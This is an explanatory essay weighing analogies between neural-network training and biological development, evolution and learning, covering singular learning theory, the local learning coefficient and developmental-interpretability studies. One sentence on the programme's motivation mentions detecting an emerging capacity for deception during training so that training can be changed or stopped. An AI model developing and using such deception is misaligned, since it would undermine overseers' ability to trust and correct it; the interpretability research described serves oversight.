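# Where the comparison between biological development and gradient-based training breaks down

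## Embryos, networks and how to judge a comparison between them

How far does training a neural network resemble the development of an animal from an egg, and where does the resemblance fail? In biological development, a fertilized egg becomes an organism through cell division, signalling between cells, specialization and growth. This process includes the maturing of the brain after birth. Gradient-based training repeatedly adjusts a network's weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) in small steps that reduce its errors on data. Some researchers who study how structure forms inside networks describe training with terms such as "body plan" and "critical period". Researchers in developmental interpretability try to understand a finished network by studying the stages of its training.

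Embryos and networks seem to differ in five ways. First, an embryo inherits a genome and a body plan, while a network starts from random numbers. Second, cells respond to nearby signals, while training lowers a single number computed for the whole network. Third, a young animal partly chooses its own experience, while engineers choose the order of the network's data. Fourth, engineers pick settings, such as the size of each training step, that have no obvious counterpart in an embryo. Fifth, development arrives at an adult form, while training ends when someone decides to stop it. Textbook simplifications of biology make some of these differences look larger than they are.

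### From egg to animal

After fertilization, the egg divides several times without growing, so one large cell becomes many small ones. The ball of cells then folds inward at one end, and at about the same time three layers form that give rise to the later tissues. Nerve cells, for instance, come from the outer layer. Groups of cells move, stick together and rearrange into organs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Developmental Biology* (2015) gives this as the standard textbook sequence for animals.

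Nearly all of an animal's cells carry the same genome throughout development. Lymphocytes, a class of immune cell, are among the few exceptions. Humans have about 200 cell types, according to a Macmillan biology textbook, and a muscle cell differs from a nerve cell in which genes are active. Gilbert and Rice (2016), in *Principles of Differentiation and Morphogenesis*, note that biologists have cloned whole mammals by moving the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg without a nucleus, so the adult nucleus had lost nothing that an embryo needs.

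Which genes a cell uses depends partly on its ancestry and partly on its neighbours. The lens of the eye shows both. Early on, cells all over the outer layer of the head contain Pax6, a protein that helps to switch genes on. When the future retina touches that layer, the cells in contact with it begin to make another such protein, Sox2. Only cells with both proteins can make crystallin, a main component of the lens, so the lens forms where the retina made contact. Gilbert and Rice point out that Pax6 also switches on its own gene, so production continues after the original signal has ended. *Molecular Biology of the Cell* (Alberts, Johnson and Lewis, 2002) treats this kind of memory as a general feature of development, in which a cell's behaviour depends on signals that reached its ancestors as well as on its present surroundings, and no central controller directs the millions of cells.

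According to the same textbook, the genome ultimately determines the pattern, though Gilbert and Rice note that diet and stress can cause the same DNA to produce different bodies.

The brain keeps changing after birth, and experience then plays a large part, because the activity of nerve cells affects which connections form. This process differs from the building of an embryo, and few theorists have worked on either. The Transmitter's *Computational and systems neuroscience needs development* reports that roughly 2 percent of talks and abstracts over ten years at COSYNE, a leading conference on computational neuroscience, dealt with development. Most of those abstracts concerned the period after birth. Judging by that count, there is little mathematical theory of development to apply to networks, especially for the embryo.

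The borrowed vocabulary comes from the study of development both before and after birth. "Body plan", "axis" and "differentiation" come from embryology. "Critical period" (a window in which a lack of normal experience does lasting harm) and "plasticity" come mostly from the study of brains after birth. Evidence that one group of terms fits a network is little evidence that the other does, since a network could have a critical period and no body plan. Some uses of developmental terms do not concern training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a "growth spurt" in the complexity of models' language when researchers prompted them to speak as one-year-olds and then as two-year-olds. Prompting does not change a model's weights, so this increase did not come from growth inside the network.

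### From random weights to a trained network

Before training, engineers fix the network's architecture, meaning the number of layers, the parts in each layer and how they connect. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied a small transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. It has two layers, each with eight attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. Its roughly three million weights start out random, so its predictions are worthless before training.

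The network gives each of the 5,000 tokens in its vocabulary, which are words or fragments of words, a probability of coming next. The loss on one example is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of one hundredth gives 4.6, and equal probabilities for all 5,000 tokens give about 8.5. Training is meant to reduce L, the average of these losses over many examples. Wang and colleagues note that a change in the weights may improve predictions of computer code and worsen predictions of poetry, yet leave this average almost unchanged.

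Each training step applies the rule

w ← w − η∇L

where w is the whole list of weights, ∇L (the gradient) gives for every weight the rate at which L would rise if that weight rose, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Take a toy network with one weight and the loss L = (w − 3)², and start at w = 0, where the loss is 9. The gradient there is −6. With η = 0.1 the weight moves to 0.6 and the loss falls to 5.76, and further steps bring the weight close to 3. With η = 1.1 the first step overshoots to 6.6 and the loss goes up, to 12.96. A real run does the same for millions of weights at once.

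Computing the gradient over a whole dataset would take too long, so each step uses a small sample of examples, called a batch, and moves the weights in a direction that is only roughly right. Wang and colleagues ran 50,000 such steps and compared copies of the weights, called checkpoints, saved after 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900 steps. They also trained the same architecture three more times with different random starting weights and a different order of batches. Researchers call such repeats runs with different seeds, after the number that starts the random number generator. Researchers can also reload a checkpoint, change one thing and continue training from there as often as they like. No embryologist can make the same embryo develop twice, so claims about networks are unusually easy to test by comparison.

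Training a chatbot has two phases. Pre-training is the long phase of predicting text from a very large collection. Post-training then adjusts the same weights, using examples of good answers or scores for the model's own answers, until the model follows instructions. Pre-training is a poor match for the womb, and post-training for school, because pre-training consists of exposure to data from its first step. In that respect, it already resembles life after birth more than the building of an embryo. Wang and colleagues' paper nonetheless uses embryological terms to describe a pre-training run.

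### Hesse's three parts of an analogy

A comparison needs a list of what corresponds to what, and researchers have not settled on one. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, Chris Olah, who blogs as colah (2021), offers several correspondences that he calls speculative. He compares the network to a brain, an organism and an ecosystem whose species are features, and elsewhere compares weights to DNA or neurons to genes. Wang and colleagues treat pieces of text, rather than any part of the network, as the "cells". Their counterpart of a cell's gene activity is a set of measurements of how each attention head bears on the prediction of the next token. Different lists can each be legitimate, since *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements look alike. But a conclusion drawn under one list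 does not automatically hold under another.

In the 1960s, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse gave an account of how such lists support conclusions. She called the properties that both sides share the positive analogy, those that only one side has the negative analogy, and those that nobody has yet been able to place the neutral analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates this by comparing a gas to a swarm of billiard balls. Balls and molecules both have mass, but only balls have colours. Whether the two scatter in the same way was an open question, and such questions are where an analogy suggests new research. The answers can support the analogy or count against it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Bohr's model of the atom worked for hydrogen but failed for atoms with more than one electron.

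Hesse held that the shared properties in an analogy should be causally related to the property one hopes to find, however many there are. John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, quotes her guideline that an argument becomes weak or invalid if the differences tend to prevent the predicted property. She also held that the less familiar side must not lack any essential property of the better-known one. Physicists had long reasoned about heat as a fluid because it flows from hot places to cold ones. Hesse considered that analogy unacceptable once friction was found to turn work into heat, since a fluid cannot be created.

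Here she probably asks too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) objects that nobody can tell which differences are essential before knowing what the analogy is for, and gives an example from geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area; by analogy, of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube should have the largest volume. The box's extra dimension is not an essential difference here, because one proof for rectangles uses only the fact that positive numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. This holds for three numbers as well as for two, and the areas of a box's three different faces are three such numbers, whose product is the square of the volume. The philosopher Paul Bartha built his account of analogy on this point. In his account, we state the connection on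 the familiar side precisely, see which properties it uses, and then ask whether any of those is missing on the other side.

Cells in an embryo divide, whereas a network in ordinary training keeps the parts it started with. This difference does not affect the argument that structure in a network appears in a repeatable order, as it does in embryos, and that checkpoints can therefore be compared across seeds. But it does undermine the expectation that an early error in one weight will spread as a mutation does, from a cell to all its descendants, because weights have no descendants. An early error may still spread through a network in some other way, but the embryo is not evidence for that.

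### Telling a prediction from a new name

Some borrowed terms only give a known fact a biological name, which is relabelling. Others lead somewhere. Four questions separate them:

1. Did the term lead to a claim that nobody already had?
2. Could the claim have turned out false?
3. Did anyone test it against an explanation that uses no biology?
4. What happened to the term when the claim failed?

Benjamin Franklin's 1749 argument about lightning does well on the first two questions. Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, observed that metal points attract laboratory electricity, admitted that nobody knew whether they attract lightning, and asked for the experiment. The question about rival explanations is needed because training is a mathematical procedure with consequences of its own. If ordinary reasoning about gradients already implies a result,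 that result doesn't support the comparison with biology.

The Stanford entry on analogy gives an example of an analogy that failed. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and searched the light that atoms emit for the frequencies of a vibrating body. Quantum theory later explained that light in an entirely different way. The search was still a respectable failure, because its predictions were specific enough to be shown wrong. According to the entry, it is worse when an analogy becomes so entrenched that researchers produce data to fit it.

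An invented example shows how the test works. A team trains a language model with ten seeds and finds, in every run, six attention heads that are active early on but contribute nothing after step 20,000. The team calls them milk teeth. So far this only relabels what the team already knew. But a milk tooth also keeps a place open in the jaw, and if a child loses one too soon, the neighbouring teeth can drift into the gap and make the adult tooth come in crooked. From this the team predicts that deleting the six heads at step 5,000 will leave the finished model permanently worse. This prediction is new, and it could be false, because other heads might take over the work and the final loss might be the same as usual. Deleting the heads at step 25,000 should do no harm, but that doesn't count as a prediction from the comparison, since the team already knew that they contribute nothing by then.

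Suppose the usual final loss is 3.00, with differences of about 0.02 between seeds, and the runs whose early heads (the "milk teeth") were deleted at step 5,000 end at 3.12, as predicted. This may only show that any damage at that step sets a run back permanently. To check, the team takes intact copies of the same checkpoint and adds random noise to other weights, enough to raise the loss immediately by as much as the deletion did. If these runs also end near 3.12, general damage is enough to explain the result, and the comparison with milk teeth has added nothing. If they recover to 3.01, the result gives real support to the idea that the early heads hold a place open, though other explanations may remain.

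Suppose the runs without milk teeth end at 3.00 after all. The team can drop the claim and conclude that nothing in the network corresponds to the drifting of neighbouring teeth, moving that property from the neutral analogy to the negative analogy. Or it can keep the name and explain that these must be the milk teeth of an animal with a very stable jaw. If it keeps the name this way, no result of the experiment would have counted against the term.

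## The case for studying training as a form of development

Developmental interpretability began in 2023, when AI alignment researchers met specialists in singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics. Most interpretability research studies the parts of a trained network. The new programme's founders wanted to study how those parts form during training, as developmental biologists explain an animal's organs by the steps that build them from an embryo.

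They expected that much of a network's structure would appear in phase transitions. In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in the large-scale order of a material, as when water freezes. If researchers could detect such changes during training, they could look at what had just formed. If it was something dangerous, such as a capacity for deception, they could change the training or stop it.

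The programme also needs networks to resemble one another. No two mice are the same, but their organs fit together in the same way and do the same jobs. Without this regularity, biologists would have to study each mouse separately. The founders argued that interpretability depends on a similar regularity among networks. They hoped to find it partly because, in physics, very different materials obey the same laws near certain phase transitions. The regularity among mice comes largely from inheritance, though, so regularity among networks would need a different source.

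### Valleys that split

The founders had a mathematical likeness in mind, so weights need not resemble cells. An embryo and a network in training are both dynamical systems, meaning that a rule, perhaps with some randomness, takes the system from its present state to its next one. In training, the state is the list of weights and the rule is the gradient step. For a cell, the state can be the activity of its genes. In 1957 the biologist Conrad Waddington pictured a developing cell as a ball rolling down a slope of branching valleys, each ending in a different cell type. The mathematician René Thom took the idea further in 1972. According to Wang and colleagues, he proposed that the stages of an embryo's development correspond to "catastrophes", points at which such a landscape changes form.

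A one-dimensional landscape shows what Thom meant. Let the height at position x be x⁴ − ax². When a = −2, there is one valley, at x = 0. When a = 2, there is a hilltop at x = 0 and valleys at x = −1 and x = 1. If a rises slowly from −2 to 2, a ball resting at 0 will end up in one valley or the other, even though a changes smoothly throughout. Places where the slope is zero, such as valley bottoms and hilltops, are critical points. The valley splits at a = 0, where the landscape is x⁴, which is much flatter near its lowest point than an ordinary valley like x². Mathematicians call a critical point this flat degenerate.

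On this view, a system's critical points and their degeneracy largely determine its stages of development, whatever the system is made of. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites work on developing blood cells as evidence that this holds in real, noisy biological systems.

Because this case rests on shared mathematics, it is hard to refute by pointing out that networks have no cells or genes. But the same mathematics also describes a plastic ruler that buckles when someone presses on its ends. If training shares only this mathematics with embryos, it is no more like an embryo than like the ruler, and nothing specific to biology follows. The correspondence is also incomplete. In an embryo, signals from other cells can act as the parameter a and reshape the landscape under the ball, whereas in ordinary training the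 loss function stays the same and only the weights move.

### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory fills the gap with the amount of data. Its central quantity, the local learning coefficient, measures how degenerate a solution is. Take a solution w*, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher than the loss at w*. As ε shrinks towards zero, so does this volume, and

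V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

where λ is the local learning coefficient. (In some cases the exact formula has an extra logarithmic factor.)

Suppose a network has two weights and the loss is L = w₁² + w₂². The settings with a loss of at most ε form a disc of radius √ε, whose area is πε. The exponent of ε is 1, so λ = 1. Now let the loss be L = w₁², so that w₂ has no effect, and let w₂ range from −1 to 1. The low-loss settings form a strip 2√ε wide and 2 long. Its area is 4√ε, so λ = 1/2. Lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes the disc 100 times smaller but the strip only 10 times smaller.

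Steepness does not affect λ. If L = 100w₁² + w₂², the disc becomes an ellipse with a tenth of the area, but its area still shrinks in proportion to ε. A flatter valley does lower λ. If L = w₁⁴ and w₂ is free, the region is a strip 2ε^(1/4) wide, and λ = 1/4. Roughly, each weight with a quadratic valley adds 1/2, each weight with a quartic valley like Thom's adds 1/4, and each weight that does not affect the loss adds nothing. A direction can be free even if every weight affects the loss. When the output depends only on the sum of two weights, one can rise while the other falls by the same amount, so the pair counts as one weight. A lower λ therefore means a simpler solution.

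In Bayesian statistics, a learner spreads its belief over all possible weight settings. With n examples, most of the belief goes to the region where nL + λ ln n is lowest. Suppose a simple solution has a loss L of 0.50 and λ = 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.49 and λ = 20. At 5,000 examples, the simple solution is preferred because it scores 2,585 and the complex one scores 2,620. At 20,000 examples, the scores are 10,099 and 9,998, so the complex solution is preferred. The switch comes at about 9,100 examples. n plays the same role here as a did in the landscape that split, because it grows smoothly while the preferred solution changes abruptly.

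Gradient training keeps only one setting of the weights and doesn't spread probability over many, so Hoogland and colleagues treat the Bayesian process as an analogy that motivates their method. They have some earlier evidence for the analogy from small autoencoders (networks trained to reproduce their input). In these networks, Bayesian learning and gradient training both jumped between ways of encoding the data, and the estimated coefficient jumped with them.

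Nobody can measure a volume in three million dimensions directly, so Hoogland and colleagues use a random walk that starts at a checkpoint. Each step combines a push downhill, random noise and a pull back towards the starting weights. Their estimate is

λ̂ = c × (average loss during the walk − loss at the checkpoint)

where c sets how strongly the walk prefers low loss. If we ignore the pull, the walk visits a setting with a probability proportional to exp(−c × rise in loss). For the loss w² the average rise is then 1/(2c), which gives an estimate of 1/2, and for w⁴ it is 1/(4c), which gives 1/4. These are the right exponents. The estimates for all the checkpoints of their language model took about 200 hours on one graphics processor.

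### Five stages in a small language model

The language model in this experiment has the same two-layer design that Wang and colleagues later used in their embryology study. Hoogland and colleagues plotted the estimated λ against training time and placed a boundary wherever the curve levelled off. These boundaries divided training into five stages, most of which are hard to see in the loss curve. They then looked for changes in what the model did and how it did it.

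| Stage | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It learns common runs of three and four tokens and starts to use a token's position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Some first-layer heads begin to look back at the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Two second-layer heads complete the induction circuit |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

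If "A B" has occurred earlier in the text and A appears again, the induction circuit predicts B. First-layer heads record at each position which token came just before. Second-layer heads then attend to the position after an earlier A and copy its token. Hoogland and colleagues illustrate the result with the opening of a Harry Potter novel. The model's vocabulary splits the name Dursley into "D", "urs" and "ley", and during LM3 and LM4 the model becomes much better at completing the name after its first appearance.

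Preparation for the circuit begins earlier, during LM2. The heads that will later form it start to read and write the same internal information before there is any measurable change in the model's output or in what the heads attend to. Researchers who studied only the finished network would miss this preparation. Similarly, Pax6 is present in the outer layer of the embryo's head before the lens of the eye forms.

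How the team found the match between stages and changes affects how much it proves. The stage boundaries came from λ alone, without information about bigrams or heads, which counts in the method's favor. But the team searched for changes to go with the stages, and a long enough search can find something for almost any division. The search found nothing for LM5, which suggests that it was not so permissive. The boundaries also depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the tolerance for treating a stretch as flat. The first four stages appeared in all five seeds. In three of the five, LM5 split into further stages late in training, where the estimates are noisy.

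Hoogland and colleagues repeated the experiment with a network of about 50,000 weights that learns to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. They again found five stages in all five seeds. Common measures of curvature, which describe how steep the valley is, missed three of the four boundaries between stages.

λ fell during LM3 in the language model and during the third and fourth stages in the smaller network, where many weights in the normalization layers (which rescale the signals between other layers) went to zero. This simplification is a problem for the theory behind the experiment. In the Bayesian example above, more data moves the learner towards a more complex solution, and in the best-understood theory of simple networks, complexity also grows during training. A fall in λ at equal loss would be consistent with the theory, but Hoogland and colleagues say that a full account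 of the simplification is an open problem. Their title uses the word "drives", but they leave to future work whether changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure.

### Whether the stages are phase transitions

The definition of λ assumes that the weights sit at a minimum of the loss, but during training the loss is still falling. A random walk from such weights might drift downhill, and the estimate would then be a poor measure of the volume around the starting point. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge this and find it surprising that the estimator works as well as it does. They obtained stable values throughout training when they pulled the walk strongly enough towards the checkpoint. They suggest that the weights may sit at a critical point of another landscape that shifts as training proceeds, and mention Waddington as a precedent. Without a description of that landscape, the estimate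 is a useful indicator, but its meaning early in training remains uncertain.

The founders also conceded that it is unclear what a phase transition within one training run would be. Physicists define phase transitions for large collections of particles, and a training run is more like the path of a single particle. The founders conjectured that sudden changes in training are still phase transitions in the sense of singular learning theory, because the shape of the loss landscape governs both.

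One alignment researcher who admires the programme has questioned why it centres on phase transitions, since singular learning theory might explain why networks perform well on new data, which would matter whether or not training has abrupt transitions. Others have answered that abrupt transitions matter for safety because observers can anticipate problems by extrapolating from gradual changes, but not from abrupt ones.

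That answer explains why abrupt transitions would be important if they were common, but it does not show that they are. The induction circuit, the programme's best example, is only partly abrupt. By one measure, its heads begin to work together gradually from about step 2,000, and the increase becomes steeper near the start of LM4. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be more gradual. If they are right, their stages would still be useful for describing when something formed, but the comparison with freezing water would be a poor guide to how it formed.

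### Tokens as cells

The local learning coefficient gives one number per checkpoint, so it can show that something changed without showing what. Wang and colleagues wanted a picture of the whole model. Their basic measurement, the susceptibility, tells how one attention head bears on one prediction. They disturb the weights slightly, many times over, and observe whether the disturbances of a head that harm the model's predictions in general also harm the prediction of a particular token y after a particular text x. In symbols,

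χ = −Cov(rise in overall loss from disturbing the head, loss on y after x − overall loss)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. Suppose that half the disturbances of a head do nothing, and the other half raise the overall loss by 0.02 and the loss on the token by 0.10. The second quantity then rises by 0.08, the covariance is 0.0004, and χ is −0.0004. The negative sign means that the head favours the token, or "expresses" it. A positive sign means that the head works against it.

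The model has sixteen heads, so each token in its context gets a list of sixteen numbers, one per head. Wang and colleagues treat this list as biologists treat the gene activities of a single cell. They mapped 260,000 tokens in context, from thirteen collections of text, using UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep near neighbours together when it flattens many dimensions into two or three. Embryologists also use UMAP to map cells. The points formed a long, thin body, which the team calls the rainbow serpent, with bands of different kinds of token along it.

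The serpent's body is long because most of the variation lies along one direction. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which points are most spread out (PC1), then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread (PC2). PC1 accounted for 98.81 percent of the variance at step 900 and 95.19 percent at the end of training. Tokens that nearly all heads favour lie at the "posterior" end, and tokens that nearly all heads oppose lie at the "anterior" end. PC2 runs from "belly" to "back" and mostly separates tokens that complete a repeated pattern from word endings. Among the pattern-completing tokens, PC2's share of the variance rose from 2.3 to 6.4 percent between steps 9,000 and 17,500, and the serpent visibly thickened. These steps almost exactly match LM4, the period in which the induction circuit forms.

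With 95 percent of the variation along a single line, there is little structure to compare to a body's anatomy, and "anterior" and "dorsal" are names for the directions that the analysis found. The rise to 6.4 percent is better evidence than the UMAP picture because it is calculated directly from the sixteen-number lists. It agrees with what was already known about the induction circuit, so it is more a check on the method than a discovery.

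Wang and colleagues also found a new structure, the "spacing fin". Some blank spaces and line breaks had left the main body by step 9,000 and later rejoined it as a fin. These were mainly spaces that follow other spaces, as in indented computer code. The further out a point lies on the fin, the more spaces precede it, up to several hundred. The team concluded that the model has some mechanism for distinguishing and counting spaces, perhaps spread over many heads, but they have no explanation of how it works.

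UMAP can create clusters that are not in the data, and it distorts large distances. Wang and colleagues therefore reran it with very different settings and discarded any feature that did not appear every time. The fin is visible only with UMAP and not in a plot of the first three principal components. The evidence for counting does not depend on UMAP, because the average susceptibilities of spaces change with the number of spaces before them. The fin may also depend on the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Its small vocabulary leaves many spaces as separate tokens, and Wang and colleagues accept that another tokenizer might make the fin less prominent or lead to other structures.

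The comparison between seeds bears on the argument about mice, because all four seeds produced a serpent with similar bands and a fin but used different heads to do it. Counting from zero, the induction heads are numbers 6 and 7 of the second layer in the first seed, number 0 in the second, number 6 in the third, and numbers 1 and 3 in the fourth. This is roughly what the founders had hoped for. The path to the fin varied more, with spaces breaking away from the body in only the first two seeds. Since all four networks had the same architecture and the same kind of text, the experiment shows that the layout survives a change of starting weights and batch order. It does not settle whether the layout is a body plan in the biologist's sense.

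Wang and colleagues connect the serpent to Thom by conjecturing that its changes of shape reflect specific changes in the geometry of the loss. The maps alone do not test this conjecture.

### Larger models

Three million weights is very small for a language model, and Wang and colleagues name scale as the main limitation of their study. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) studied larger models from Pythia, a family of openly available language models, mainly the one with 14 million weights. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context. Instead of reading maps, they used an algorithm that finds groups of points with many links inside the group and few leading out, and they kept UMAP only for illustration. The algorithm found 510 groups. It separates asterisks that mean multiplication from those that mark italics, and it groups different variable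 names together when they follow a multiplication sign. About half the groups match features that sparse autoencoders, another method, had found in a Pythia model with 70 million weights.

To see whether the groups exist in larger models, Gordon and colleagues used susceptibilities from those models to measure the share of each group's links that lead out of it. Random groups score about 1. The 510 groups scored well below that in every model up to 1.4 billion weights. But when the team searched the larger models for groups from scratch, it found only 241 to 358, perhaps because the random walk is less reliable in more dimensions. These results make it more likely that the measurements mean something in larger models, but they come from finished models, so they don't show whether larger models pass through the same stages.

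Other work extends parts of the programme. *Patterning* (2026) uses susceptibilities to steer which structures form, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies them to removing biases from reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during post-training. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) follows features through the training of Pythia models with 160 and 410 million weights and describes an early "scaffold" that the network seems to depend on. The evidence is correlational and does not establish how the scaffold forms.

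The most demanding test so far comes from outside the programme. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied a Pythia model of one billion weights at 154 checkpoints. They chose a task with a known solution, matching closing brackets to opening ones. By switching parts of the model off and altering their outputs, they identified 26 of its 144 components as the circuit for this task. They then measured how sensitive the model's predictions were to small changes in each component's weights. If the geometry of the loss reveals what structure is forming in a network, the two kinds of measurement should change together.

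Changes in a component's sensitivity from one checkpoint to the next tracked changes in the effect of switching that component off, with a typical correlation of 0.51. Most of this was a trend shared by the whole model, since sensitivity tracked the median effect of switching off components across the model almost as well (0.50). This supports using geometry to tell when a model is changing, but it gives less help in finding where. Ji and colleagues also counted the directions in which the data constrain each component's weights, a measure conceptually closer to λ. Changes in this count were more specific to the component, but for the bracket circuit they hardly tracked changes in its importance (0.09).

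The same work shows a problem with the random walk. In this model, standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size, which was far enough to change the predictions. When the pull was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected the pull and almost nothing about the loss. When Ji and colleagues limited their own measurements to the region where predictions stayed intact, ordinary curvature accounted for nearly the whole estimate. There seems to be little of the quartic flatness that matters in Thom's account, at least near these checkpoints.

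These results come from one model and one artificial task, and the small models of Hoogland and colleagues may behave differently. Artificial tasks may also make the method look better than it is. In the finished model, the ranking of components by estimated λ was similar to their ranking by the effect of switching them off, with a correlation of 0.64. For brackets in natural text, where Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit, the correlation was 0.16.

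## The case for comparing training with evolution or learning instead

Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher who studies training step by step, compares it to evolution rather than embryonic development. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky wrote that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra applies this line to AI, replacing evolution with stochastic gradient descent (gradient training on small random batches). Other researchers compare the network to a learning brain, or hold that it is the research field that evolves.

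### Leftovers of training

Saphra begins by arguing that researchers who look only at a finished network can easily assume that it needs any striking structure they find. In image classifiers, for example, some neurons respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. Networks performed better when researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, even though the neurons look like the means by which a network recognizes the class. Saphra suggests that they may be vestigial, like the human tailbone.

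Saphra's 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, describes other ways that history can explain a structure. The structure may depend on an earlier one, as a complex eye depends on an earlier sensitivity to light. It may have lost out to a competitor, as when an animal with a keen nose comes to rely less on its eyes. Or it may be a side effect with no function, like much of our DNA. Language models could plausibly contain structures left over from early training, because they behave so differently at that stage.

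In one example from her own work, her team trained text classifiers with many seeds and found that the finished models fell into two clusters, which handled unfamiliar text differently. The runs might have become trapped in separate basins of the loss landscape, or one cluster might have consisted of slow runs that would have joined the other with more training. Finished models alone could not have ruled out the second explanation, but the team also looked at checkpoints. They found that models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some other models did move to the better cluster.

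This is a good reason to study training, but little of it depends on the comparison with evolution. A useless neuron is left over from earlier in the same network's training, so it is more like a navel, which is left over from the individual's own development, than a tailbone, which is left over from ancestors with tails. The experiment with the cat neurons shows only that the finished network does better without them, not that they were once useful, as a vestige must have been. The Gradient essay says that gradient descent is "not literally biological evolution". Its practical advice is to repeat any analysis at several checkpoints, which someone who preferred the comparison with embryos would also recommend.

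### Blind fitting

In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue more broadly that evolution, brains and artificial networks all adjust a very large number of parameters until behaviour fits the environment, without needing to represent the rules that produced that environment. To illustrate this "direct fit", they trained a network with about 180,600 weights on 10,000 points of a sine wave, all with x between −5 and 5. The network predicted new points in that range very well but failed outside it, even though a sine wave repeats. They compare this failure to an animal dying when removed from its habitat.

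In their scheme, natural selection corresponds to the loss, generations correspond to training examples, and the overproduction of varied offspring corresponds to a large and varied set of examples. The last pairing doesn't work well, because offspring compete to survive and many leave no descendants, whereas training examples don't compete and one network learns from them all. The comparison still supports the more general point that a blind process can fit a complicated world, and that we shouldn't expect the result to follow tidy rules.

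The comparison between artificial networks and the brain is closer. Hasson and colleagues estimate that a cubic millimetre of cortex contains about 300 million adjustable connections, and experience changes these connections as training changes a network's weights. Chris Olah says he used to think the likeness between networks and brains was superficial, but changed his mind because his team kept finding things in artificial networks that neuroscientists had already found in brains.

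But if training is learning, networks learn very slowly. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, which is almost 7 billion words at six bytes per word. Hasson and colleagues cite estimates that a child hears several million words a year. A child who heard five million a year would need more than 1,300 years to hear as many words as GPT-2 trained on.

### Training as evolution, prompting as learning

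In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the AI researcher Buckman argues that gradient training is more like evolution than human learning. People can learn a skill from a few examples, while gradient training needs far more data. Training a network on a new task can also ruin its performance on an old one, whereas people don't suddenly lose one skill when they acquire another. Networks also have separate phases of training and use, which human learning lacks.

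Buckman argues that these differences disappear if gradient descent corresponds to evolution and in-context learning corresponds to human learning. In-context learning is a trained model's ability to pick up a task from instructions or examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. Pre-training slowly compresses a huge amount of text into the weights, as evolution compressed the experience of many ancestors into DNA. A session with the model is then like a lifetime, in which an individual adapts quickly.

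Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to using evolution as a guide to how AI training produces capabilities. Together, the animals in one generation go through billions of learning steps, but what they learned disappears when they die, and their successes and failures change the mix of genes only slightly. In gradient training, each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Pope's picture of animals is somewhat too simple because, as colah mentions, some pass on behaviour through social learning and antibodies through milk. Still, the difference makes it harder to infer the pace of AI progress from the pace of human evolution.

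Buckman acknowledges that his comparison is weak in one respect, since large language models have more parameters than human DNA can account for, and a model at the start of a session can do far more than a newborn baby. His scheme also has no development stage between evolution and learning. DNA cannot think, so an egg has to build a brain before any learning can start, whereas trained weights are ready for use at once.

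### Evolving specifications

Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, include evolution, development and learning in one comparison. Their population is the set of algorithms that researchers publish each year at conferences such as NeurIPS. These algorithms vary, new ones take features from older ones, and some features spread while others disappear. The written description of an algorithm is the genome, and the trained model is the organism. "Development" covers everything that turns one into the other, including writing the code, running it and training the network.

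The main concept they borrow is the deconstraint, a process that lets one part of an organism adjust automatically when another part changes. For example, blood vessels grow in response to signals from cells that need oxygen, rather than each in a position specified by genes, so a mutation that enlarges a muscle does not need a matching mutation for its blood supply. Kording had a similar matching problem in 2002, when he had to write separate code for the loss and its gradient, and any mismatch was likely to ruin the model. Twenty years later, Kaznatcheev had to write only the code for the loss, because software worked out the gradient. They argue that such tools sped up the field by making changes to an algorithm more likely to still give a working model.

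Programmers already knew that these tools saved work, so that part of the account only gives a known fact a new label. But Kaznatcheev and Kording also suggest searching past papers for components that often occur together in successful models, then writing software that tunes those components to each other. They note that work on automated machine learning already does something similar. They also admit that their account is qualitative, that nobody has identified the "genes", and that the evolving units might be scientists instead of papers.

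Researchers also change algorithms deliberately. Kaznatcheev and Kording reply that even random mutations have non-random effects on a body, because development channels them. This explains why a random change to an algorithm might work, but it doesn't make a researcher's choice random.

### Whether a training run is natural selection

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for evolution by natural selection, quoted in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026): the individuals in a population differ, the differences affect survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. A single training run has one network, no offspring, and nothing like recombination, in which an offspring combines genes from two parents.

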